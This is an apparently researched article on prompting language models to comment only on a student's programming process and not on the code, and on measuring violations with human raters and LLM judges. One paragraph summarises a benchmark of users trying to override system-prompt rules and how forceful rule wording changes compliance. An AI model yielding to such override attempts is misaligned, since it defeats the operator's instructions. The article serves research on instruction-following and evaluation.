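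For process feedback, the baseline would use the same model, settings, handout and snapshots, with only the restriction removed. Suppose each response has six comments on the code and two on the process without the restriction, and two of each with it. The restriction has removed two thirds of the code comments, reducing their share of all comments from 75% to 50%, and has added no process advice. But 100% of responses contain a violation in both conditions, so a researcher who reported only that figure would conclude that the restriction did nothing.

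The researchers should shuffle the two sets of responses together before anyone rates them. A rater who knows a response came from the restricted prompt may look harder for violations or give the model the benefit of the doubt.

### Agreement between raters

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

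If two raters agree on 90% of comments and each labels half of the comments as product feedback, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. If each labels only 10% as product feedback, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.44. The lower kappa reflects a real problem, because each rater now confirms only half of the violations the other found.

Glass and Miron saw the same effect when they compared their LLM judge with human labels. In a sample split evenly between responses the judge had labelled compliant and noncompliant, agreement was 92% and kappa was 0.84. When they reweighted the sample to match the full dataset, where noncompliance is rare, agreement rose to 97% and kappa fell to 0.44. A study should therefore publish the four counts behind its kappa (both raters say violation, neither does, only the first does, only the second does), so that readers can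 see how often the raters agreed on violations.

Agreement between people is also a standard against which to measure an LLM judge. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable AI behaviour, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and human raters and 0.76 between the humans. On that task, replacing a person with the judge would reduce consistency only slightly.

### Word searches, people and LLM judges

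A word search misses any violation that avoids the listed words. Glass and Miron tried a well-known list of phrases such as "Sorry, I can't" on their 4.2 million responses. Their judge had labeled 81% of the flagged responses compliant in all five passes. The list also missed 94% of the responses that the judge had labeled noncompliant every time. The test was unfair because the list was designed for refusals of harmful requests, which are short and formulaic. But a list of programming terms would have the same trouble telling process feedback from product feedback.

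Human readers can usually tell comments on the process from judgments of the product. Their main drawback is the time they take, and a tired reader may miss a single stray sentence in a long response. A study the size of the 2024 one, with 44 responses of eight comments each, has about 350 comments, which two people could label in a day or so. An LLM judge becomes worthwhile when someone wants to compare dozens of prompts or models.

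The published accuracy of LLM judges can be misleading. On *MCJudgeBench*, where judges decide whether a response meets each of several requirements, they were right 77% to 86% of the time. But human annotators had marked 555 of the 653 requirements as fully met, so a program that always answered "met" would have scored 85%. The judges were much worse at recognizing broken requirements, and worst at recognizing partly met ones, which they marked as met more often than as partly met. A response with seven comments on the process and one on a variable name partly meets the requirement to comment only on the process.

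Canaverde and colleagues report nearly the opposite. Their judges recognized 98% to 99% of violating answers and 85% to 91% of complying ones. The results probably differ because the violations came from different sources. Canaverde and colleagues told models to break a rule, which tends to produce blatant violations, while the responses in *MCJudgeBench* came from a small model that was trying to comply. Anyone testing a judge for process feedback should use violations from models that are trying to comply, because these are often borderline.

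Subject restrictions seem to be among the harder rules to judge. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts rules into 13 types. On "topic scope", four judge models were right between 72.9% and 83.5% of the time, and three of them scored below their own overall average. All but GPT-4o did somewhat better on rules to leave out particular content. These figures understate everyday accuracy because the benchmark discards every case on which its four labelling models agreed at the first pass. Newer models have also replaced all four judges.

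How researchers prompt a judge can matter as much as which judge they choose. When Pan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to check a whole list of rules at once and give only its verdicts, its balanced accuracy was 63%. When it checked one rule at a time and explained its reasoning first, its accuracy rose to 82%. The choice of judge also mattered less under the second method. Three judges' scores for the same set of responses ranged from 55% to 80% under the first method and from 62% to 74% under the second.

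The judge should check whether something is present. *TriggerBench* (2026) asks its judge whether the unwanted behaviour occurred and then reverses the score, so the judge never has to verify an absence. For process feedback, "Is this comment about the code itself?" is better than "Does this response avoid discussing the code?" The judge also needs the codebook. Of the inputs Kumar and colleagues varied, a statement of the requirements reduced false alarms the most.

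Running a judge several times shows which verdicts are unstable but can't correct a misunderstanding. More than half of the responses that Glass and Miron's judge flagged in any one pass were not flagged in all five. A second model, given the same instructions, caught only 8.7% of the noncompliance that people had found. It usually treated "the text doesn't contain the answer" as an acceptable reply, and repeating the question would not have changed that.

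*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious failure. Its judge checked whether a flight-booking assistant had followed four rules, such as getting the customer's confirmation before making a booking. When asked again, the judge gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but it found violations in 77% of cases, while two human annotators found them in 20%. Agreement (kappa) was 0.985 between the humans and 0.084 between the judge and the humans. In DriftBench, the judge made the opposite error, missing violations that people found.

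### Correcting for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge errs in each direction, they can correct its total. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable comments that it leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

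true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 30% of comments as violations. The true rate is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 33%. If 333 of 1,000 comments are violations, the judge correctly flags 80% of those, or about 267, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 667, or about 33. The total is about 300, which matches the 30% flagged.

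*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same correction as (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate). If this judge flagged 5% of comments, the true rate would be zero, because false alarms alone would produce that many flags. The judge overstates the violation rate when fewer than 20% of comments are violations and understates it when more are.

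Estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity requires comments that people have also labelled, and a small sample leaves both estimates uncertain. If the judge flagged 300 of 1,000 comments, and its error rates were estimated from 100 violations and 100 acceptable comments, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 40%. Ignoring the judge's errors would give 27% to 33%, which is too narrow and centred on the wrong value. Both calculations treat the comments as independent, so both intervals should be wider if the comments are clustered.

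The error rates also apply only to the unit that people labelled. If errors are independent, a judge with a specificity of 0.95 per comment will wrongly flag at least one comment in 34% of responses that contain eight acceptable comments. A researcher who wants a rate per response should measure the judge's errors on whole responses.

The correction is unreliable when the judge is very poor. Mishra and colleagues' judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 but a specificity of only 0.27, so the denominator is 0.17. The correction turns the judge's flagged rate of 77% into the true rate of 20%, but this is guaranteed because the error rates came from the same data. If the judge flagged 82% of a new batch, the corrected rate would jump to about 50%, because dividing by 0.17 multiplies any error in the flagged rate by almost six.

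Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls the bottom of the fraction J and advises checking it before trusting any correction. J should also be similar for everything being compared. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Fiedler found that applying one set of error rates to both models can produce high confidence that the less accurate model is the more accurate one.

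Comparing a restriction with its baseline carries the same risk. A model may criticize the code openly without the restriction and more subtly with it. Suppose the true violation rate is 40% in both conditions and the judge never raises a false alarm, but it catches 95% of open violations and 60% of subtle ones. It will flag 38% of comments in the baseline and 24% under the restriction. The restriction will seem to have cut violations by more than a third, even though it had no effect. To avoid this error, people need to label a sample from each condition.

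### Answers that comply by saying little

Feedback such as "Plan ahead, test often and keep going!" contains no violation, and neither does a blank response, so a researcher who chooses prompts by violation rate alone may end up with a model that gives students nothing they can use. Averaging the five scores wouldn't prevent this, since a blank response would get full marks for avoiding hallucination and for not commenting on the code.

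*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's answers can worsen when it obeys a trivial ban, such as using no commas or never writing "the". The seven older models tested obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time, but LLM judges rated their answers 14% to 48% less comprehensive. In a sample from three of the models, the restricted answers kept only half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. Scoring answers one at a time missed most of the loss. For one model, the same judge found a 3.5% drop in quality when it scored each answer alone and a 23% drop when it compared answers side by side.

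Unlike a ban on commas, which shouldn't remove any content, a ban on discussing code is supposed to remove some. A judge comparing the full responses might prefer the unrestricted feedback because it includes a code review, which the teacher didn't want. The researchers should therefore delete the product comments from both versions and compare the remaining process advice.

*The Instruction Gap* (2026) scores quality separately from violations, which include responses outside the permitted subject, and has a category for answers that decline for lack of information. However, it counts an answer as correct only if it also follows all the instructions, so the two measures overlap. For process feedback, a cleaner measure of quality is the number of specific, correct process comments in each response. To test whether a comment is specific, a rater could read it alongside the records of three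 students and try to pick the student it was written for. If it could fit all three, it is generic, even if it is true.

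## Prompt designs that reduce violations

Nobody appears to have tested a remedy on the instruction to comment on a student's process but not the code. The evidence comes from other restrictions, and for several popular remedies there is only advice. This table ranks the remedies roughly by strength of evidence.

| Remedy | Evidence that it reduces violations | Restrictions tested |
|---|---|---|
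| Checking answers, then rewriting or blocking them | Large reductions | No code, no solutions |
| Positive in place of negative wording | Controlled tests, with effects in both directions | Word counts, keywords, data format |
| Allowing reasoning | Mixed | Banned words, format |
| Restating or strengthening the rule | Mixed | Research briefs, system prompts |
| Separate sections in the answer | Few violations, but no control | Code, comments on revision |
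| Withholding the forbidden material | One comparison, with an almost guaranteed result | Essay feedback |
| Capping the number of comments | In use, but unmeasured | None |
| Listing events before commenting | Advice on similar methods | None |
| Defining the boundary with examples | Advice | None |
| Giving the reason for the rule | Advice | None |
| Showing changes in place of whole programs | A suggestion for future work | None |

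In the closest measured test of banning a subject, Castricato and colleagues simply told GPT-4 not to mention a topic. It mentioned the topic much less often, but still sometimes did.

### Checking the answer before the student sees it

The best evidence comes from programming tutors that check their own replies. Hossain and colleagues' tutor cut the rate of replies that gave away too much by more than half, compared with the same model given only a prompt. Pisan's tutor improved as its filter and instructions got stricter, and CodeHelp's final step nearly always removed the code from its replies. All three tutors were allowed to discuss the student's code without limit, so none of them tested a restriction on which subjects a model may discuss.

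Checking should still carry over fairly well, because a checker only has to answer one question about a finished comment, while a model writing feedback has to keep the code out of every sentence. Edwards and colleagues found it hard to keep the process and the code apart when giving feedback, but not when judging whether someone else's feedback had kept them apart.

When a comment strays into a banned subject, software should usually delete it. A second model asked to rewrite a complaint about an unused variable will probably produce a vaguer complaint about the same variable. Rewriting makes more sense when one sentence covers both the banned subject and working habits, since deleting it would also remove the advice on habits.

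Asking the model to check its own answer takes fewer resources but is less reliable. Tang found that models' reports on their own code overstated how well it met the constraints, and the checklists in DriftBench had the same problem.

### Positive and negative wording

Anthropic's current guide for Claude, *Prompting best practices*, advises telling the model what to do instead of what not to do. For example, it suggests asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of banning Markdown. Google's *Prompt design strategies* similarly recommends showing the model examples to follow, such as a haiku that ends as it should, instead of examples to avoid.

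Neither guide gives measurements, and the companies don't follow the advice strictly themselves. Anthropic's sample prompt for reducing lists includes "DO NOT use ordered lists". One sample in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* begins "Avoid using slop words or phrases".

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in which they wrote 100 short requests and worded the same requirement in several ways, such as "Answer using exactly N words" and "Do not use more or fewer than N words". Up to 13 models answered each version three times, and a program checked the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that complied.

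| Requirement | Positive | "Do not" | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact number of words (11 models) | 49.5 | 39.0 | 28.9 |
| A keyword used exactly once (6 models) | 77.4 | 55.3 | 44.3 |
| Between 8 and 12 words (6 models) | 89.4 | 85.8 | 80.6 |
| Only valid JSON, a data format, with the right fields (6 models) | 13.1 | 16.1 | 20.6 |

Positive wording did best on the first three requirements and worst on the fourth. Even for exact word counts, whether the wording was positive or negative didn't fully explain the scores. The clumsy "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" scored 50.1%, about the same as the positive version. In a further test with nine models, the plain positive version scored 54.9%, while another positive version, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", scored 36.7%, not far above the 33.8% for "avoid".

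The wordings that held up best all contain the phrase "exactly N words", and the ones that did badly don't. Zhan and colleagues don't mention this pattern, and it may be a coincidence, since it rests on about ten sentences. But it suggests that an instruction works best when it states the target in the most ordinary words, with or without a "not" in front of them.

Models may misread negative wording. In the keyword test, 58.9% of answers left the keyword out under the "avoid" version, compared with 22.8% under the positive version, possibly because some models took "avoid" as applying to the keyword itself. People seem to have less trouble with negative wording. Five annotators all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" asks for exactly N words, but that wording lowered the models' compliance by 12.2 points.

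These results are hard to apply to a ban on discussing code. The researchers took a word count, which is naturally a positive requirement, and reworded it as awkward negatives. A ban on a subject is already negative, and rewording it positively changes the instruction. "Comment on how the student worked" leaves open whether the model may also comment on the code. The final prompt in the 2024 study was worded positively this way, and the model still discussed the code.

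A sensible prompt names the permitted subject plainly and includes a short ban. In its guide to Gemini 3, for example, Google warns that a broad ban such as "do not infer" can stop the model from doing basic arithmetic on the figures in a document. Google instead recommends telling the model to calculate and draw conclusions from the text, then adding "Do not introduce external information."

### How many rules a prompt can hold

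Prompts for feedback tend to grow as teachers add rules about tone and length, then rules against code and jargon. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (August 2026), Mariya Vasileva measured what happens as rules accumulate.

The study used 36 types of rule that a program can check, including a forbidden word, a fixed number of paragraphs and a sentence that correctly states its own length. Software combined them into 4,527 prompts with 1 to 12 rules each, leaving out the combinations it identified as impossible. One sample prompt requires a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, with no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Fifteen models answered every prompt.

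The average chance that a model followed any given rule fits a simple formula, where k is the number of rules in the prompt:

chance of following a rule = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

The chance of following any given rule was 72% with one rule in the prompt, 56% with four and 41% with eight. The chance of following every rule fell much faster, to 5.7% with eight rules. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven rules, Claude 4.7 Opus at six, and 12 of the 15 models at three or fewer.

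Breaking one rule made a model only slightly more likely to break another. The main exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences, where one mistake broke several rules at once. The paper concludes that no choice or arrangement of rules prevents the decline. A prompt becomes more reliable only if the model gets better at following each rule or the prompt contains fewer rules.

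Vasileva also tried three remedies, each on three models. Telling the models to plan before writing made no consistent difference. When the models reviewed and corrected their answers, the share that met every rule rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus. Taking the best of five answers helped more, and the largest gains were 22 to 24 points. But this was less than half of what five independent attempts should have gained, because the models tended to fail on the same prompts each time. This method also requires a checker that can recognize the good answer.

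The study probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary prompts. Many of its rules are more like puzzles than anything a teacher would ask for. Some failures were refusals, and others came from limits on output length. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro first fell below 50% at five rules instead of three. Newer models are probably better. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better at following long instructions, though its guide gives no figures.

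As prompts added more rules, models also kept following some kinds better than others. With eight or more rules in the prompt, they followed the ban on a single word about 89% as often as when it stood alone. Compliance with rules about structure, such as a fixed number of sentences, fell twice as fast as compliance with rules about words. The study left out restrictions on subject because a program can't check them. Compliance with a ban on discussing code might fall slowly, as it did for the banned word, or faster, as it did for rules that a model has to keep track of throughout its answer.

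A model given a long feedback prompt is likely to break at least one of its rules, and adding another rule may make it follow the most important one less reliably. A teacher could cut the rules that matter least and use software to enforce the ones it can check, such as a maximum length. OpenAI and Anthropic now also recommend shorter prompts, though for other reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that instructions carried over from older models can add noise or make answers mechanical. Anthropic removed more than 80% of the standing instructions from Claude Code, its programming tool, with no measurable loss on coding tests, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. Those tests measure how well the model writes code, so they don't show whether it obeyed restrictions as well as before.

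### Restating the rule and allowing time to think

CodeHelp stated its ban on code five times, but its answers could still contain code. DriftBench's checkpoints made models review the brief, which clearly helped some models and hardly changed others. In one of Tang's smaller experiments, one model designed a program and a second wrote it. Giving the second model the original constraints again made no detectable difference, though each condition had only about a dozen runs.

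A more forceful rule may help up to a point. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models keep to a system prompt when a user asks for something that conflicts with it. Average compliance was 78.3% with a simple rule and 93.2% with one that explicitly rejected attempts to override it, but compliance fell to 85.0% with the strictest wording. Results varied by model. Qwen3-235B improved at each step, from 33.1% to 70.6% to 82.0%, while DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1% at the last step. Anyone who writes a forceful rule, such as one in capital letters, should check that it helps the model they use.

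Advice and evidence also differ somewhat on where to put the rule. Google says that Gemini 3 may drop a negative instruction that comes too early in a complex prompt, and recommends putting it last. One of Google's prompt templates ends by repeating the main constraints. Anthropic also advises putting instructions after long documents. In Vasileva's study, a rule's place in the list had almost no effect, but those prompts were short, while a feedback prompt may have thousands of words of code between the rule and the answer.

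Reasoning helped in the Taboo study and had small, mixed effects on compliance with format rules in Senthil Kumar's study. Neither result is much evidence about whether reasoning helps a model avoid a banned subject. Most of the strongest models now reason by default, so teachers will often get any benefit without asking for it.

### Explaining the boundary

Google recommends always including examples in a prompt and says they can control the scope of a response, among other things. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. Nobody seems to have measured how well they keep a model to an assigned subject. Lohr and colleagues defined each type of feedback in their prompt and got mostly compliant answers, but they didn't test the prompt without the definitions.

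Examples should help most where the boundary is unclear. A model hardly needs an example to recognize that a comment on indentation is about the code, but it may need one to see that "List the functions you need before you start typing" is acceptable while "Divide this program into functions" is not. Showing both the acceptable and the forbidden comment departs from Google's advice to show only what the model should do, and the forbidden one could conceivably prompt more of the same. The model may also copy the acceptable one, since Google warns that too many examples can make answers stick too closely to them.

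Edwards and colleagues note that teachers disagree about what good process is. Some want students to design the whole program first, and others prefer them to start small and revise. No one could fairly judge a model's advice unless the model knew the teacher's view. A sentence in the prompt on what the course teaches would supply that view and give the model more to say about the process.

Anthropic's guide also recommends giving the reason for a rule. In its example, "NEVER use ellipses" becomes an explanation that software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. The model can then apply the reason to cases the rule doesn't mention. This should help when a prompt restricts what the model may comment on, because no list of forbidden comments is complete. But the guide reports no comparison of prompts with and without reasons, and none of the experiments on restrictions seems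 to include one.

### Changing what the model sees

Withholding the code is the surest way to prevent specific comments on it, because a model can't criticize a variable name it hasn't seen. This works even if the model ignores instructions. In the essay study, Gemini never mentioned revision when it had only the finished essay. A model that knows only that someone has written a program can still make generic remarks, such as recommending clear variable names.

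The model can see the process only through the code. One compromise is to show it the changes between snapshots (diffs) instead of a new copy of the whole program each time. Edwards and colleagues suggest testing this, mainly to reduce cost. Diffs should also make the order of the work easier to follow, and they remove the complete program that prompts a review. However, a diff still contains code, and a bad variable name in a newly added line may stand out even more.

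A stronger design gives the model a list of events instead of the student's code. Ordinary software can make the list by comparing two snapshots and recording, for example, that the student added 30 lines or replaced the same five lines again. If a language model writes the list, it can also describe what the code was for, but it may include judgments. In that case, the feedback should come from a second request that contains only the list.

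Doing both steps in one request is simpler and resembles Anthropic's suggestion that Claude quote the relevant parts of a long document before using them, though Google recommends splitting complex tasks into separate prompts. But in a single request, the code is still in the context when the model starts to comment. Vasileva's planning instruction failed, which is another reason not to expect much from a preliminary step alone, although writing a plan isn't the same as collecting evidence.

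### Sections, labels and caps

If a model is likely to comment on the code anyway, the prompt can provide a separate section for those comments. In Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez's study, models rarely put code outside its assigned section. In the essay study, most of the two-part responses kept remarks about revision in the right part. Neither study tested the same prompt without the sections.

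Sourcery, a company that sells automated code reviews, recommends letting the model write the comments it is inclined to write, having it label each one, and filtering out the unwanted kind in a later step. For process feedback, the model would label each comment "process" or "code", and software would hide the code comments. This is the company's working practice, not an experimental finding. It also depends on the model labelling its comments correctly, which may be hardest in the cases where it would have strayed into judging the code.

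A cap on the number of comments is easy to add and should reduce the number of responses that contain a violation, because a shorter response gives the model fewer chances to stray. That count can overstate the improvement, since the share of comments about the code may stay the same. The cap reduces that share only if the model puts process advice first. If it ranks a bug as most important, a limit of one comment could leave no process advice.

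Edwards and colleagues tried prompts with and without a set number of suggestions, but they don't report how the results differed. A prompt in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) had a similar cap. It asked for a brief hint, banned code changes and test cases, and ended with "Focus on one important issue." In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, students who received single-issue feedback made the smallest changes between submissions but solved the assignments at about the same rate as the others, so a cap needn't harm students. However, both prompts asked about the student's code, so these results don't show whether a cap keeps a model on the process.

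### The 2024 prompt, rewritten

Here is a new version of the final prompt from the 2024 study, written for the number pyramid assignment and with an invented record:

> This record shows how a beginner wrote a program that prints a pyramid of numbers. Each step lists what changed since the previous saved version. Step 1 added 9 lines. Step 2 added 6 lines inside the loop. Step 3 replaced 5 of those lines, and step 4 replaced the same 5 again. Step 5 added 31 lines, including 2 functions. Write to the student about how they planned, built up and revised the program. Another teacher is reviewing the program itself, so do not comment on it. Give one or two suggestions for how to work next time, and name the steps that each one is based on. If the record doesn't support any, say so. For example, "List the functions you need before you start typing" belongs in this feedback, but "Divide this program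 into functions" belongs in the other teacher's review.

Nobody has tested this prompt. Some of the changes have better support than others.

The biggest change is that the prompt no longer includes the student's code. Software can list the steps by comparing snapshots, so the model never sees a variable name or an inefficient loop. A one-line description replaces the handout, because another assignment's handout contained hints about efficiency that one response repeated. The prompt doesn't mention testing, since the snapshots don't show when the student ran the program. If the log recorded runs, the list should include them and the prompt should permit comments on testing.

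The new prompt puts the record before the instructions, as both Anthropic and Google advise. The old prompt put the instructions first, followed by up to 16 versions of the program. The new prompt also drops the role of teaching assistant, because teaching assistants normally review code and Google warns that Gemini 3 sometimes ignores instructions in order to stay in character. But Anthropic recommends giving Claude a role, so dropping it is little more than a guess.

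The prompt names the permitted subject in ordinary words and ends with a short ban, which the original lacked. The sentence about the other teacher explains the ban and should be included only if it is true. The two examples mark the boundary where people might also hesitate.

The prompt allows at most two suggestions because there are few kinds of process advice. Asking for step numbers should discourage generic advice, and it lets a teacher check each suggestion against the record. The prompt also lets the model make no suggestion, because a model that has to make one may comment on variable names instead of the process.

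That makes about six instructions, the most that GPT-5.5 could follow at least half the time in Vasileva's much harder test. Software can take over some of the work by counting the suggestions and checking that the step numbers exist. A separate request could then ask a model, for each suggestion, "Is this comment about the program itself?", and software could delete any suggestion that gets a yes. This last step has the best evidence of all, but that evidence comes only from other kinds of restriction.

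Testing the prompt properly would require comparing at least four versions: the 2024 original, the original with the ban added, the new instructions with the full code, and the new prompt as it stands. If only the last one worked, hiding the code would have reduced violations, not the wording.

### What the restriction costs

A restriction removes some useful comments. The student whose `factorSum` function returned an unused count would not hear about it. But the student who got the false advice about `random.randrange` would have been better off without it.

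Hiding the code also makes the process advice vaguer. One model in the 2024 study praised a student for experimenting with the random number generator before relying on it. A list of line counts would have shown only that a few lines were added and removed, not that they were an experiment. The strictest design therefore loses some of the best feedback in the original study. Diffs would keep more of it but lead to more violations.

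Rules can also suppress too much. Anthropic warns that instructions against heavy formatting, written for earlier models, can make Claude Fable 5.1 leave out structure that the content needs. Checkers can cause a similar problem, as when Hossain and colleagues' tutor withheld or rewrote some acceptable answers. If feedback contains only two suggestions, wrongly withholding one removes half of the feedback.

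Each extra request takes time and money. In the 2024 study, Claude 3 Opus took an average of 28.6 seconds to respond and GPT-4 Turbo took 30.2. Today's models run at different speeds, and a checker that answers yes or no writes very little. Still, a student waiting for help will notice the delay if the system writes a list, drafts the feedback, checks it and then has to start again. The delay matters much less for feedback that arrives after the deadline. A short record would offset some of the expense, since companies charge for the text a model reads as well as what it writes.

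### A separate place for comments on the code

A teacher who has arranged a separate review of the program loses little by telling the model not to comment on it. But if the model's feedback is all the student will get, it may be better to ask for two labelled sections, one on how the student worked and one on the program. The student can then tell which comments apply to this program and which to use when writing the next one. The teacher can also limit the length of each section, so that a long list of faults doesn't crowd out the advice on working habits.

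Software could hold back the second section until the student submits the exercise, or show it only to the teacher, who could pass on anything urgent. This would keep useful warnings without giving away the answer. It would also produce a count of how often code comments turned up in the wrong section.

Asking the model for two sections, one on the process and one on the code, is a poor choice when the student can see both and would go straight to the list of bugs. It is also unsuitable for a study of whether the model can comment only on the process, because it removes that restriction. In most other cases, a teacher who wants both kinds of feedback should ask for both.
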